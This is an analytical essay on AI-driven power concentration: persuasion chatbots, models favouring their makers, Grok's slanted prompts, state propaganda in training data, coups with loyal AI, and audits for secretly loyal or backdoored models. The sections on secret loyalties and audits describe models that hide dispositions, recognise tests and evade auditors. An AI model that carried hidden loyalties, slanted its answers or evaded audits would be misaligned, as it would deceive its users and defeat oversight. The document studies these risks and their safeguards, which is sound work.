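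The covert chatbot rarely had a chance to argue. It mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw it mention the subject, even though Velez and colleagues added features that steered people towards economic topics. Its arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words on basic income compared with 212 in the open conversation. Users whose habits gave it more chances to argue saw its arguments more than twice as often, but changed their minds no more than other users did.

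This is good evidence that a company could not quietly change its users' politics by slipping arguments into conversations about other things. To have a larger effect, the company would have to raise the subject more often or argue harder, and users would be more likely to notice. Even with this restrained approach, users rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it.

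The contrast between 1 and 21 points exaggerates the difference, because Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards. If that effect faded as much as AI's effect did in Hackenburg's experiments, it would shrink from 21 points to about 3 within a year. A 1-point shift, if real, could also matter. If half the voters in a referendum used the same chatbot and it raised support among them by 1 point, the margin would change by 1 point.

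The experiment also leaves out the situation in which an assistant has the most influence. When a legislator's aide asks for a summary of a bill, the assistant can slant its answer or omit an important objection without having to raise the subject itself. Few people ask assistants how to vote. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure of about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026. But influencing a few hundred aides could matter more than influencing millions of ordinary users.

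### Do assistants protect their makers?

Some AI models discuss negative news more favourably when it is about the company that built them. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, had 21 models from seven companies discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Other AI models scored how favourable each answer was, without being told who had built the model that wrote it. Finke and Casper then estimated how much more favourable each company's models were to their own maker, adjusting for how bad each story was and how positive each model was in general.

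On their scale, 0 means no favouritism and 1 means that a model always defends its maker completely and always condemns the others. xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. Models from Google, Meta and Alibaba showed no favouritism. *Value Leakage* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.7 gave slightly better odds that the technology behind today's chatbots would lead to human-level AI when the question mentioned Anthropic. OpenAI's models showed no such preference, and Google's Gemini gave slightly worse odds when the question mentioned Google.

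A user could not detect effects this small, because each answer may look reasonable by itself. The cause is unclear. A company might deliberately train its models to protect its reputation, or it might do so accidentally, for example by training them on text its employees wrote. Finke and Casper also consider it possible that a model develops the tendency even if nothing in its training is meant to produce it. The newest models from the four companies showed the least favouritism, which could mean that the problem is shrinking or that newer models are better at recognising a test.

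### How an owner changed Grok's answers

Developers can change a chatbot's behaviour within minutes by editing its system prompt, the written instructions it receives before the user's question. The best-documented political example is Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. The New York Times asked Grok 41 political questions under the successive prompts that xAI had used from May to July 2025, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*.

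Under the May prompt, Grok declined to say whether the American left or right had been more violent since 2016. In June, Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" after it told a user that right-wing violence tended to be deadlier. By 6 July, xAI had instructed it to be "politically incorrect", and it answered that the left was associated with more violent incidents. By 11 July, its answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues, according to the newspaper passage quoted in FlowingData (2025). A business version without these instructions gave much more neutral answers, so the instructions very probably caused the slant.

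Changes this blunt are easy to notice. After the "politically incorrect" instruction, Grok praised Hitler, and xAI apologised and temporarily withdrew the instruction. Two months earlier, one employee had added an instruction about "white genocide" in South Africa, and Grok brought up the subject in conversations about baseball. IT-Online reported that xAI said the change was unauthorised and promised to publish Grok's system prompts.

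Published prompts do not show what a company changes through training. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) found that Grok's answers about abortion changed between the versions available in February and July 2026, but outsiders could not tell whether xAI had intended this. Grok was also the only assistant tested whose answers about guns tended to match the user's stated position on abortion. Users who keep getting answers they agree with have little reason to suspect a slant.

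An owner's influence also does not always take the obvious form. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compared biographies of 1,614 American politicians in Wikipedia with those in Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Grokipedia's biographies of conservatives leaned further right than Wikipedia's, and its biographies of the most liberal politicians leaned further left. Republicans in races where Musk's political group had spent money got no significant extra help. The paper found no sign of simple favouritism, though the software it used to measure slant can't always distinguish describing a politician's views from endorsing them.

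### How states influence assistants

China influences its own companies' models by law. Rules that took effect in August 2023 require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and many services must also pass a security assessment before release. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60% of the time and DeepSeek about 36%, while no American model refused more than 3% of the time.

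A false answer is harder to notice than a refusal. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist. Chinese models also refused often in English, and they differed much less from American models on less sensitive subjects. Both findings suggest that regulation matters more than language or technical weakness, although Pan and Xu say they have not proved this.

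A government can also influence models it does not regulate, because developers train them on text from the web. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined the Chinese part of a public collection of training text. It matched 1.64% of the documents to news the state had scripted or selected, about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%.

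To test whether such text affects a model's answers, Waight and colleagues further trained an open-weight model on state-scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, it gave a more favourable answer about China's government than the original model nearly 80% of the time. Commercial models' answers were consistent with training on similar text. In 75% of comparisons, human judges who did not know which language each answer was originally in rated the answer to a Chinese question as more favourable to China than the answer to the same question in English. Across 37 countries, models also tended to give more favourable answers about a government in its own language if the country had little press freedom. Good Authority reports the same pattern for GPT-5.5.

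None of these findings is decisive alone, and companies do not disclose what they train their commercial models on. Waight and colleagues think the influence has so far been unintentional. But now that governments know about it, they have a reason to publish more propaganda. People who use an assistant only in their own language have nothing to compare its answers with.

Speakers of smaller languages are especially exposed to state propaganda. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media made up as much as 17.8% of web text in Uyghur. Developers can filter out propaganda, as *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes for Russian sources. But only 12% of the Chinese documents that Waight and colleagues matched came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would miss most of the documents. Filtering also lets developers decide what counts as propaganda.

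### Choosing what people see

The owner of a social media feed can influence people by choosing whose posts they see. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment in which nearly 5,000 American users of Musk's platform X were randomly assigned to an algorithmic feed or a chronological one. After seven weeks, people who had switched to the algorithmic feed held more conservative opinions.

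An earlier experiment found that turning off Facebook's algorithm had no measurable effect on political attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues offer an explanation based on X, where people began following conservative activists because of the algorithm and kept following them after it was turned off. Turning off an algorithm therefore may not undo its effects.

The experiment doesn't show that anyone at X intended this effect, since an algorithm designed to keep people reading could produce it by accident. The experiment also predates X's use of large language models to recommend posts. Musk said in 2025 that Grok reads every post on X for this purpose. An AI assistant can also choose what people see when it searches the web and cites sources, and its user may see three articles without learning that a fourth contradicted them.

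### Keeping the important facts secret

Secrecy works even on people who distrust everything an assistant tells them. If a company secretly automated its AI research, legislators might spend a year debating models the company had already replaced. Most people would have no reason to object, because they wouldn't know anything had changed.

Companies and governments have some legitimate reasons for secrecy. 80,000 Hours points out that it may be hard to reveal what an AI system can do without leaking sensitive information. But companies and governments benefit when outsiders can't see how much power they have. Rapid progress makes this worse, because only people with the best AI may be able to keep up with events.

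Governments can require companies to disclose what their models can do, what instructions they train the models to follow, and how they use the models internally. Governments can also protect employees who report wrongdoing. These measures would help much more than teaching people to spot bias, which doesn't help when the information is never published.

### Can people who rely on a few assistants still coordinate?

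Almost everyone would lose from extreme power concentration, so people have reason to unite against it. To do so, they would have to notice what was happening, discover that others were worried too, and agree on a response. In a profile for 80,000 Hours, Hadshar calls anything that erodes people's ability to understand events and coordinate in their own interests "epistemic interference", whether or not anyone intends it.

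Relying on a few assistants could have this effect even if each were usually right. Suppose nine members of a committee each get independent advice that is right 70% of the time. If they follow it and vote, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. If all nine consult the same assistant, they will be right only 70% of the time, because they will all make the same mistakes. If that assistant is biased on the question, the vote will not correct the bias.

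The same thing could happen to a whole country. In one of Hadshar's scenarios, the government considers blocking a merger between two AI companies. Citizens ask their AI assistants about it. The two companies built most of these assistants, which argue persuasively that the merger serves the national interest, so nobody has to censor its critics. 80,000 Hours says this danger is less well studied than seizures of power or economic concentration, and doubts that it could cause extreme concentration on its own.

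The opposing view is that AI could make the public harder to fool. If several companies compete, users can ask one company's assistant about another company. Finke and Casper's results suggest that this would often help. AI could also read thousands of pages of contracts for a local newspaper, or help people with similar concerns find one another. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI substantially reduced belief in conspiracy theories.

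Competition protects people much less when the competitors want the same thing. All the leading AI companies might prefer weak regulation, for example, and their assistants could then all be slanted toward it. Finke and Casper's test could not detect this, because it measures whether a company's models favor that company over other AI companies. Competition might also reward assistants that agree with their users. People would then share fewer facts, which could make it harder for them to coordinate.

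Three kinds of evidence would help decide between these views. Surveys and usage records could show how many people check important answers with a second assistant or another source. Audits could compare answers about AI policy with the views of independent experts, which would reveal a slant that every company shared. The most useful evidence would come from an experiment that gave groups one slanted assistant, several competing assistants or none, then tested whether each group could discover a threat to its interests and agree on what to do. If the groups with competing assistants did best, the case for epistemic interference would be much weaker. Existing experiments measure individual opinions, so they can't settle a question about coordination.

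### Ideological power and the other domains

All four routes create ideological power, in the broad sense that includes control over what people know as well as what they believe. Whoever holds this power can use it to weaken resistance elsewhere. Workers are less likely to bargain over the profits from automation if they do not know how large those profits are. Voters will not punish a government for surveillance they have never heard of. Soldiers who believe a false account of an emergency may obey an order they would otherwise have refused.

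## Replacing soldiers and officials with loyal AI

A ruler who controls what people know still needs soldiers and officials to carry out his orders, and any of them can refuse. Many coups fail for this reason. If AI systems did these jobs and obeyed one person, that person could seize power, or keep it illegally, without having to persuade anyone.

### Why coups need so much cooperation

On 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. A commander later testified that Yoon had told him to drag the legislators out, but the troops did not do so. The 190 legislators in the chamber voted unanimously to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it within hours. When the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025, it partly credited this outcome to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

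In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied 471 coup attempts from 1950 to 2000, about half of which failed. According to a review in War on the Rocks, he treats coups as coordination games, in which each player does best by doing what the others do. He rejects other scholars' comparisons of coups to battles, which the stronger side wins, and to elections, in which officers back the side they prefer. An officer who ends up on the losing side may go to prison or worse, so most officers try to work out which side their fellow officers expect to win and join it, even if they would have preferred the other.

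Coup plotters try to seize the broadcasting station early because a broadcast reaches everyone at once, and each listener knows that the others have heard it too. Game theorists call this common knowledge, and Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* notes how much Singh relies on the idea. Governments can use broadcasts in the same way. In April 1961, French generals seized Algiers to stop Algeria from becoming independent. President de Gaulle ordered soldiers on television and radio not to obey them. Conscripts heard him on their transistor radios, many stopped cooperating, and the revolt collapsed within three days.

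Singh's theory may give too little weight to what officers believe in. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* cites one of his own cases, in which mid-level officers loyal to the government arrested the plotters. On either explanation, the plotters failed because others would not go along with them.

Rulers already in power face the same problem. A dictator depends on a ruling coalition of generals, security chiefs and party leaders, who keep him in office and could remove him if they acted together. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Milan Svolik counted 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders overthrew 205 of them, far more than popular uprisings did. Even a very brutal dictator therefore shares some of his power to keep these insiders content.

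### The arithmetic of refusal

Suppose a plan needs 500 people and fails if any one of them refuses, and each independently has a 1% chance of refusing. The chance that all 500 comply is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. If the plan needs only 10 people, the chance that all of them comply is about 90%.

People's decisions to refuse are not independent, because they hear the same news and watch one another. Suppose the coup is equally likely to look unstoppable or doomed, and each person has a 0.01% chance of refusing if it looks unstoppable and a 1.99% chance if it looks doomed. The average chance of refusal is still 1%, but the chance that all 500 comply rises to about 48%. Plotters therefore have a lot to gain from making the coup look likely to succeed.

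A single refusal is also rarely enough. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. He went to prison, and other commanders took the army into the city.

AI changes this arithmetic by reducing the number of people a plan needs and by making refusals among the machines that replace them almost perfectly correlated. If 500 robots run the same model, and there is a 1% chance that the model would refuse a certain order, there is roughly a 99% chance that all 500 will obey it. But if the developer has reliably trained the model to refuse illegal orders, all 500 will refuse, which no human army could guarantee. The outcome therefore depends heavily on who decides how the model behaves and who can change it later.

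### AI that openly obeys an office-holder

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how AI could remove the need for human cooperation. They consider AI that is better than the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. No AI system can do all of this yet. The paper identifies three dangers: AI that is openly loyal to a leader, AI that is secretly loyal to someone, and a small group with exclusive access to the most powerful systems.

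Open loyalty could arise without anyone planning a coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a country buys robot soldiers during a crisis with a rival. The head of state is commander-in-chief, so he can reasonably argue that the robots should obey him. The developers train them to follow both the law and his orders, but nobody decides which comes first when they conflict. Later he gives an illegal order and some of the robots carry it out.

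Such a force would not have to replace the whole army. Forethought notes that a few battalions have been enough for past coups when they could keep other units from intervening. Keeping those units out is also the most doubtful step in a military coup that relies on machines. In the past, other units stayed in their barracks partly because their officers were unsure what everyone else would do. They might be much less hesitant to attack a few thousand machines holding the parliament, so the machines would need to be strong enough to deter or defeat them.

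An elected leader could also use obedient AI to gradually remove checks on his power, a process political scientists call backsliding. This would not require robots. Governments have many legal powers that they seldom use because they lack the staff. A tax authority with unlimited AI auditors could examine every donor to the opposition, and each audit might be lawful. AI would also replace the officials who now delay improper orders or tell journalists about them. Forethought is particularly worried about bodies that exist to check the executive, such as electoral commissions.

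Leaders already replace officials they distrust, but they lose expertise and can't be sure the new staff are any more loyal. After the failed coup of 2016, Turkey's government dismissed more than 100,000 public employees and had to find other people to do their work. A government with capable AI could avoid both problems. The last step, from a weakened civil service to a leader nobody can remove, is more doubtful. Forethought suggests that superhuman political strategy and persuasion could help a leader win landslide elections. But persuasion wears off, opponents can use AI too, and an unpopular leader can still lose an election if he fails to rig it.

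### Secret loyalties

A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition in an AI system to serve a particular person or group. A secretly loyal system would appear to work for the army or company that used it, but would favour that person or group when it mattered. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* distinguishes this from open favouritism, such as a published instruction to favour someone, which voters, customers and regulators can at least object to.

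Forethought thinks the leaders of AI companies are the people most likely to create an AI system loyal to them. Today a chief executive would need help from skilled staff, who might refuse or report the plan. If AI systems did the company's research, he could order them to do the work instead. They might then pass the loyalty on to each new generation of models, including models that other organisations later used to design or control weapons. A foreign government or a senior official could try something similar.

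The plan could fail at any stage. Suppose the loyalty has to survive five stages, such as a new round of training or a military inspection. If it has an 80% chance of surviving each, it has only about a 33% chance of surviving all five. The most doubtful step is that a disposition planted in a company's internal systems would still work as intended, and still be hidden, in weapons that several other organisations had built and tested. This is much easier to imagine if one company is so far ahead that nobody else can check its work.

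In July 2025, users found that xAI's Grok 4 sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering politically sensitive questions, which looks a little like a secret loyalty. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* reports that xAI said the behaviour was unintended and came from information the model had about its own origins. A secret loyalty has to be intended, so if xAI was right, this was not one. The incident still shows that a widely used model can defer to a particular person without its developer announcing it.

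### Exclusive access to powerful AI

A small group could also gain power by having much better AI than anyone else. Companies may never release models that can design weapons. Within a company or government project, executives and senior officials could cite security as a reason to keep the best systems to themselves. Once AI did the research, only a handful of people might know what the systems could do.

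Forethought describes several ways to use such an advantage. Someone with far better hacking tools could disable some of an army's autonomous weapons and take over others, particularly if most of them shared the same flaws. If most officers relied on the same AI system for advice, whoever controlled it could also have it tell all of them at once that a coup had broad support. In Singh's terms, this would serve the same purpose as capturing a broadcasting station, except that each officer would think the advice was meant for him.

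In the most ambitious scenario, a company with a huge lead in AI builds its own military force. It replaces its staff with AI, invents new technology very quickly and builds factories full of general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up, the company switches the factories to making weapons. Building an army has always taken many workers, some of whom would reveal the plan, but automated design and manufacturing might need almost none.

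AI could design a weapon without anyone outside noticing, but mass-producing it in secret would probably be hard because production takes land, metal, electricity and deliveries. A company could, however, explain an ordinary robot factory to inspectors, so the danger is greatest if it can convert the factory to weapons faster than a government can respond. Forethought therefore wants governments to regulate factories by what they could produce instead of what their owners say they are for.

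The three dangers make one another worse. An executive whose AI researchers openly obey him can have them build secret loyalties into later models. A head of state with a superior AI adviser can ask it how to get obedient systems into the army, and whether those systems would support him.

### What tests have found about hidden dispositions

Researchers build models with hidden dispositions to test whether auditors can detect them. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) gave small open-weight models secret loyalties. Auditors who could only question the models mostly missed the loyalties, while checks of the training data worked better.

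In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 behaviours that it would not usually admit to. The behaviours included flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made up to ten guesses about what it was hiding. At least one guess was right 35.5% of the time when the investigator could only chat with the model, and 58% of the time with the most useful extra tool. Some tools that had worked well in isolation did not help the investigator, which ignored them or misread their output.

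Asking a model whether it has a secret goal is unreliable because it can produce false confessions as well as false denials. In *Did you lie?* (2026), a model with no planted objective gave false confessions on 4 of 22 questions, including a claim that it had a hidden goal it was not supposed to disclose.

Other methods examine a model's internal activity. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that translates this activity into text. Without access to the training data, an auditor using the tool found a planted motive 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% using other tools. Anthropic calls the test a toy example and warns that the translations can be wrong.

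The newest results are better but cover very small models. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) had an AI reviewer examine a one-page summary of how a model's parameters had changed since an earlier, trusted version. The reviewer flagged 40 of 47 tampered models and only 7 of 320 clean ones. But it missed all 48 models that Bulut tampered with using a different type of training, and it was not clearly better than a simple script. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), GPT-6 Astra spotted one kind of tampered model in all ten runs and another kind in seven.

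These experiments show that people can give a model a hidden disposition and that auditors sometimes find it. They do not show how well an audit of a frontier model would work if the developer had tried hard to hide something. Bulut's tampered models, for example, were not designed to fool his reviewer. A more capable model might also recognise an audit and behave well until it was over. Anthropic's tool found signs that Claude suspected a test on 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of the ordinary conversations it examined.

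*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that secret loyalties should be easier to catch than unwanted goals that arise by accident, because a secret loyalty serves someone in particular. Auditors can test for loyalty to likely suspects, and the post estimates that there are only about 25 high-priority ones, or up to 2,000 counting everyone with inside access. Whoever the AI serves also has to give it instructions, which may leave a record. A conspirator inside one company has probably not corrupted its competitors' models too, so a government can have several companies' models check one another.

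This last advantage could disappear if one company pulls far ahead, because weaker models may not be able to check its models' work. The post considers this more likely than not. By that reasoning, defenders would lose one of their best tools when they most needed it.

### How far armies are from doing without people

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human input. Armies already use weapons with some autonomy. Some Ukrainian drones, for example, can steer themselves over the last stretch when jamming cuts the pilot's signal. But a coup that used weapons without pilots would still need the many other people those weapons depend on.

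| Type of force | What the machines do | Who could still refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted drones | Fly, and fire when a pilot tells them to | Pilots, commanders, ground crews, suppliers |
| Autonomous weapons | Find and attack targets after launch | Commanders, ground crews, suppliers |
| A force that needs no people | Also launch, repair, supply and guard themselves | Nobody except the person giving the orders |

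No army is close to having a force that needs no people. The US Air Force, for example, has needed well over 100 people to keep a single armed drone patrol in the air around the clock. But Forethought's scenarios do not require a fully automated force, since a plotter who needed 20 technicians instead of 5,000 soldiers could choose all 20 personally.

The United States is reorganising its forces around autonomous systems. On 30 September 2026, Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*, 2026). A combatant command directs forces from several services, such as the army and navy. The new command's purpose is to advance autonomous and robotic capabilities across all the services (Trevithick, *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon*, 2026). Each service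 will also set up its own component of the command (Myers and Tucker, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). An internal memo of 30 November sets a target for the command to start work by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

None of this suggests that anyone at the Pentagon wants an army without people. A specialised command could be a safeguard if it developed strict rules about who may give which orders. But if it came to direct a large share of the country's autonomous weapons, choosing its commander would matter much more than choosing an ordinary general.

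### What governments have said about human control

The 128 states that belong to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva in November 2026 but could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). The campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 governments in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to opposition from the United States and Russia. The states did agree to start drawing up rules. According to The Science Diplomat, experts have two years to write them, and nobody has decided whether they will be binding.

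The United States and China have made looser statements. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. In its own account, China said more generally that AI should remain under human control.

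These statements would do little to prevent a coup even if both countries kept to them. They are meant to stop machines from deciding whom to kill without any person being responsible. A president who ordered robots to surround the legislature would be a human in full control of his weapons. To prevent that, a rule would have to require the consent of several people who were free to refuse.

### Reasons to doubt that it would work

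Coups are very rare in mature democracies. Singh's data, as Lawfare summarises them, show at least one attempt between 1950 and 2000 in 80% of countries in sub-Saharan Africa and 67% of those in Latin America, but rich democracies have had very few. Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found in *Modernization* (1997) that between 1950 and 1990 no democracy collapsed in a country richer than Argentina had been in 1975. Forethought replies that mature democracies are safe largely because their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. If machines replaced the soldiers, the record would no longer be much of a guide to the risk. This reply is persuasive about military coups but less so about what follows them, because a usurper in a rich democracy would also face courts, local governments, journalists and millions of people accustomed to having rights.

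Sending in the police or cutting off the electricity seems a good way for a government to stop a company's private army, as long as officials know what the company is doing and do not rely on its AI for their own defence. These powers do not protect against a plot by the head of the government. Governments are much better protected against companies than citizens are against governments, so a coup by an office-holder seems more plausible than one by a company.

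Rivals will have AI too, which other companies could use to expose a plot and other branches of government could use to defend themselves. But a coup can succeed in a few days with a temporary local advantage. Excellent AI advisers would do little to protect a legislature that had no forces of its own if the robots outside obeyed the president. Rivals' AI is more useful for inspecting systems before an army deploys them.

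Unreliable AI should also deter coup plotters, who cannot rehearse realistically and face prison or death if they fail. Their machines might refuse orders, misunderstand them or report the plot. Like auditors, plotters could not be sure that a model that obeyed in a private trial would do the same when the order was real. This deterrent is strong with today's models, which still do unexpected things. It would weaken as AI became reliable enough for armies to trust with weapons, and a leader who expected to go to prison anyway might take the risk.

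### Safeguards

Forethought's main proposal, like Cotra's for AI companies, is that AI should follow the law even when a superior orders otherwise. Human soldiers already have a duty to refuse clearly illegal orders, and the proposal would extend that duty to AI forces. The rule is hard to apply in a constitutional crisis, when a president and a court may each insist that the other is breaking the law. A president could also have his own AI write a plausible legal argument for every order. Forethought tentatively suggests a simpler rule for such cases, which is that autonomous weapons should never fire on their own country's citizens, so that only human troops could act against a rebellion at home.

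Armies could also require several people to approve major orders. If five officers had to agree, and each independently had a 20% chance of supporting a coup, all five would agree only about 0.03% of the time. But if the plotter could appoint the five, the chance might be close to 100%, so the rule's protection depends on how the officers are chosen. Forethought suggests instead keeping the ordinary chain of command and giving each junior officer a small group of machines, so that a general could use a large force only through many human subordinates. Both arrangements slow an army down, and commanders will object if they expect to fight an enemy whose machines respond in seconds.

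Buying from several suppliers limits the damage if one of them has corrupted its systems. If four suppliers each provided a quarter of an army's robots, a secret loyalty in one supplier's machines would leave three-quarters of the force able to resist. This works only if the suppliers are independent. If all four used the same company's AI to design their robots, that company might still be able to corrupt all of them. Forethought also recommends an off-switch that people control and that does not depend on the AI's judgement.

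Within AI companies, auditors would need to examine the training data and code as well as the finished model. Several people would have to review important changes, and the company would keep a digital fingerprint of each model to detect alterations. *AI Integrity* (2026) rates insiders' technical capability as high because they know the systems and have legitimate access to them. Forethought therefore wants security that works even against the chief executive. Because the chief executive could dismiss the staff responsible for that security, they would have a better chance of maintaining it if a law or government contract required it.

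A leader determined to take power could still remove many of these protections. Forethought argues, however, that most people who might seize power would do so only if given an easy opportunity, so safeguards that make a coup difficult and conspicuous could prevent most attempts. Leaders also have a reason to accept the safeguards early, while none of them knows who would be in a position to carry out a coup.

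### Developers' rules against helping with a seizure of power

Some developers have already written rules of this kind. Anthropic's document on Claude's values forbids the model to help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the armed forces or the economy, whatever justification the person offers. For less extreme cases, it instructs Claude to consider whether the person is gaining power by fair means such as elections, remains accountable to the courts and the press, and is acting openly. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, rules out using the company's models to undermine people's autonomy or participation in civic life.

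A model can recognise a request to plan a coup, but most of the tasks involved in taking power look ordinary. Lobbying is legal, and searching for flaws in military software is the same task whether the person wants to repair them or exploit them. Forethought therefore recommends that companies keep records of how people use their most powerful models and look for patterns across many conversations. Someone independent would have to review the records of how the company's own leaders use the models.

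The rules may also not cover the models that matter most. When Anthropic published its document in January 2026, it said that the document applied to its general-purpose models and that some specialised models did not fully fit it. A developer might write separate rules for military systems. The Department of War has already excluded Anthropic for refusing to drop two conditions, and a government that wants a model without such rules can look for another supplier or train an open-weight model itself. The rules would restrain governments far more if the law required every supplier to adopt them and inspectors could check that military versions followed them.

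### Military power and the executive

Loyal AI would mainly concentrate military power, because whoever commands the machines could use force without soldiers' consent. The executive is best placed to benefit, because a head of state already lawfully commands the armed forces, can buy weapons in secret and can declare an emergency. A company's leader would have to build a force or subvert someone else's.

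A ruler who seized power with loyal AI would also be harder to remove than past dictators. After an ordinary coup, the new ruler owes his position to the officers who helped him, and they can turn on him. A ruler who relied on AI instead could dismiss even his closest allies, and strikes would not hurt him much if AI also ran the economy. If this happened in the country with the most advanced AI, other countries might be unable to resist him.

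## How the mechanisms combine, and how likely the extreme outcomes are

A ruler who planned to rely on obedient machines would still need money to build them, AI good enough to run them, and a way to keep opponents from organising beforehand. Each of the seven mechanisms could help meet these needs, and each weakens a different check on power.

| Mechanism | Who gains most | Domain where it starts | Domain it spreads to | Check it weakens |
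|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of building frontier AI | Largest developers and their suppliers | Economic | Political | New competitors |
| Self-reinforcing advantages | Leading developer or country | Economic | Military | Existing rivals |
| Replacement of human labour | Owners of AI and other capital | Economic | Political | Strikes, and the state's need for taxes on wages |
| Merging of private infrastructure with the state | Executives and senior officials | Political | Military | The ability of companies and governments to restrain each other |
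| Surveillance | Governments in office | Political | Economic, when employers use it | Organised opposition |
| Control of information | Owners of assistants and feeds, and some states | Ideological | Political | Informed voters |
| Loyal AI soldiers and officials | Heads of government | Military | Political | Refusal to obey |

The three mechanisms that start in the economic domain mostly favour companies, while those closest to physical force mostly favour governments. A company that wanted to rule would therefore have to obtain physical force, and a head of government would have to obtain AI that he usually cannot build.

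Writers disagree about which mechanism matters most. *extreme power concentration a map and research directions* treats the replacement of labour as the main cause. 80,000 Hours describes three routes: power grabs, in which someone uses AI to seize an existing institution; economic forces, which make someone rich enough to bypass institutions; and epistemic interference, which stops people from understanding events and acting together. The experts it consulted disagreed about which route is most important, but it worries most about all three combined. Someone who seizes a government or a leading company can more easily get rich and control what people hear. Wealth buys political influence, which makes a power grab easier. Epistemic interference stops people from organising against the other two.

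### A chain led by a company

80,000 Hours illustrates the combination with a fictional company, Apex AI. Its rise has five links.

1. In 2029 Apex's AI becomes as good as human scientists at AI research, and its abilities then improve very quickly. Competitors, including Chinese ones, begin the same process within months.
2. The US government fears that China will overtake it, so it merges American AI development into a classified project under a nine-member council. Apex gets three of the seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers.
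3. By 2032 AI companies provide most federal tax revenue. The president proposes to block a merger that would give Apex and its rival Paradox 60% of the compute behind American AI. The council's economic models predict collapse if he does, and the proposal dies. **This is where the chain is most likely to break.**
4. The two companies' AI systems come to draft most of the council's proposals, evaluate the options and filter what other members see.
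5. By 2035 the US economy has tripled while others have stagnated, and the council decides which countries receive help with AI. The executives could seize the council outright, but they already get the decisions they want.

The merger is the weak point in the scenario because the government can still stop a company, as its ban on Anthropic's technology showed. The fictional president allows the merger because of a forecast from AI systems that secretly favour Apex, a bias that weaker models cannot detect. A real president could consult economists or a company with no stake in the merger. But he might hesitate to fight the companies that paid for most of his government and kept it ahead of China.

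In Cotra's version of the chain, the company uses its best AI to build its own weapons, so it doesn't need seats on a council. A reader named Linch replied that governments are much more likely to nationalise AI companies, partly or fully. Nationalisation would stop the company from gaining power this way, but it could concentrate power in another way.

### A chain led by a head of government

An elected leader would start with lawful command of the army but with courts, a legislature and an election ahead of him.

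1. He obtains AI without conditions on how he may use it. The US government demanded this from Anthropic, and Stead and Hobbs call that dispute a "warning shot".
2. He uses the AI against challengers. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* describes leaders, elected or not, who subdue the opposition with better surveillance and law enforcement.
3. He replaces officials and enough soldiers with AI that obeys him personally. **This is where the chain is most likely to break.**
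4. He ignores a court ruling or an election result, and nobody who could enforce it is willing to try.
5. He uses his country's AI to dominate other countries. Forethought suggests that anyone who wanted to take over the world might do best to begin with a coup in the United States, or whichever country leads in AI.

Replacing soldiers with machines would take years. The legislature would have to pay for the machines, several companies might build them, and officers would test them before relying on them. A president's term could end first. If he defied the courts before the machines were ready, he would depend on human troops, as South Korea's president did when he declared martial law in 2024.

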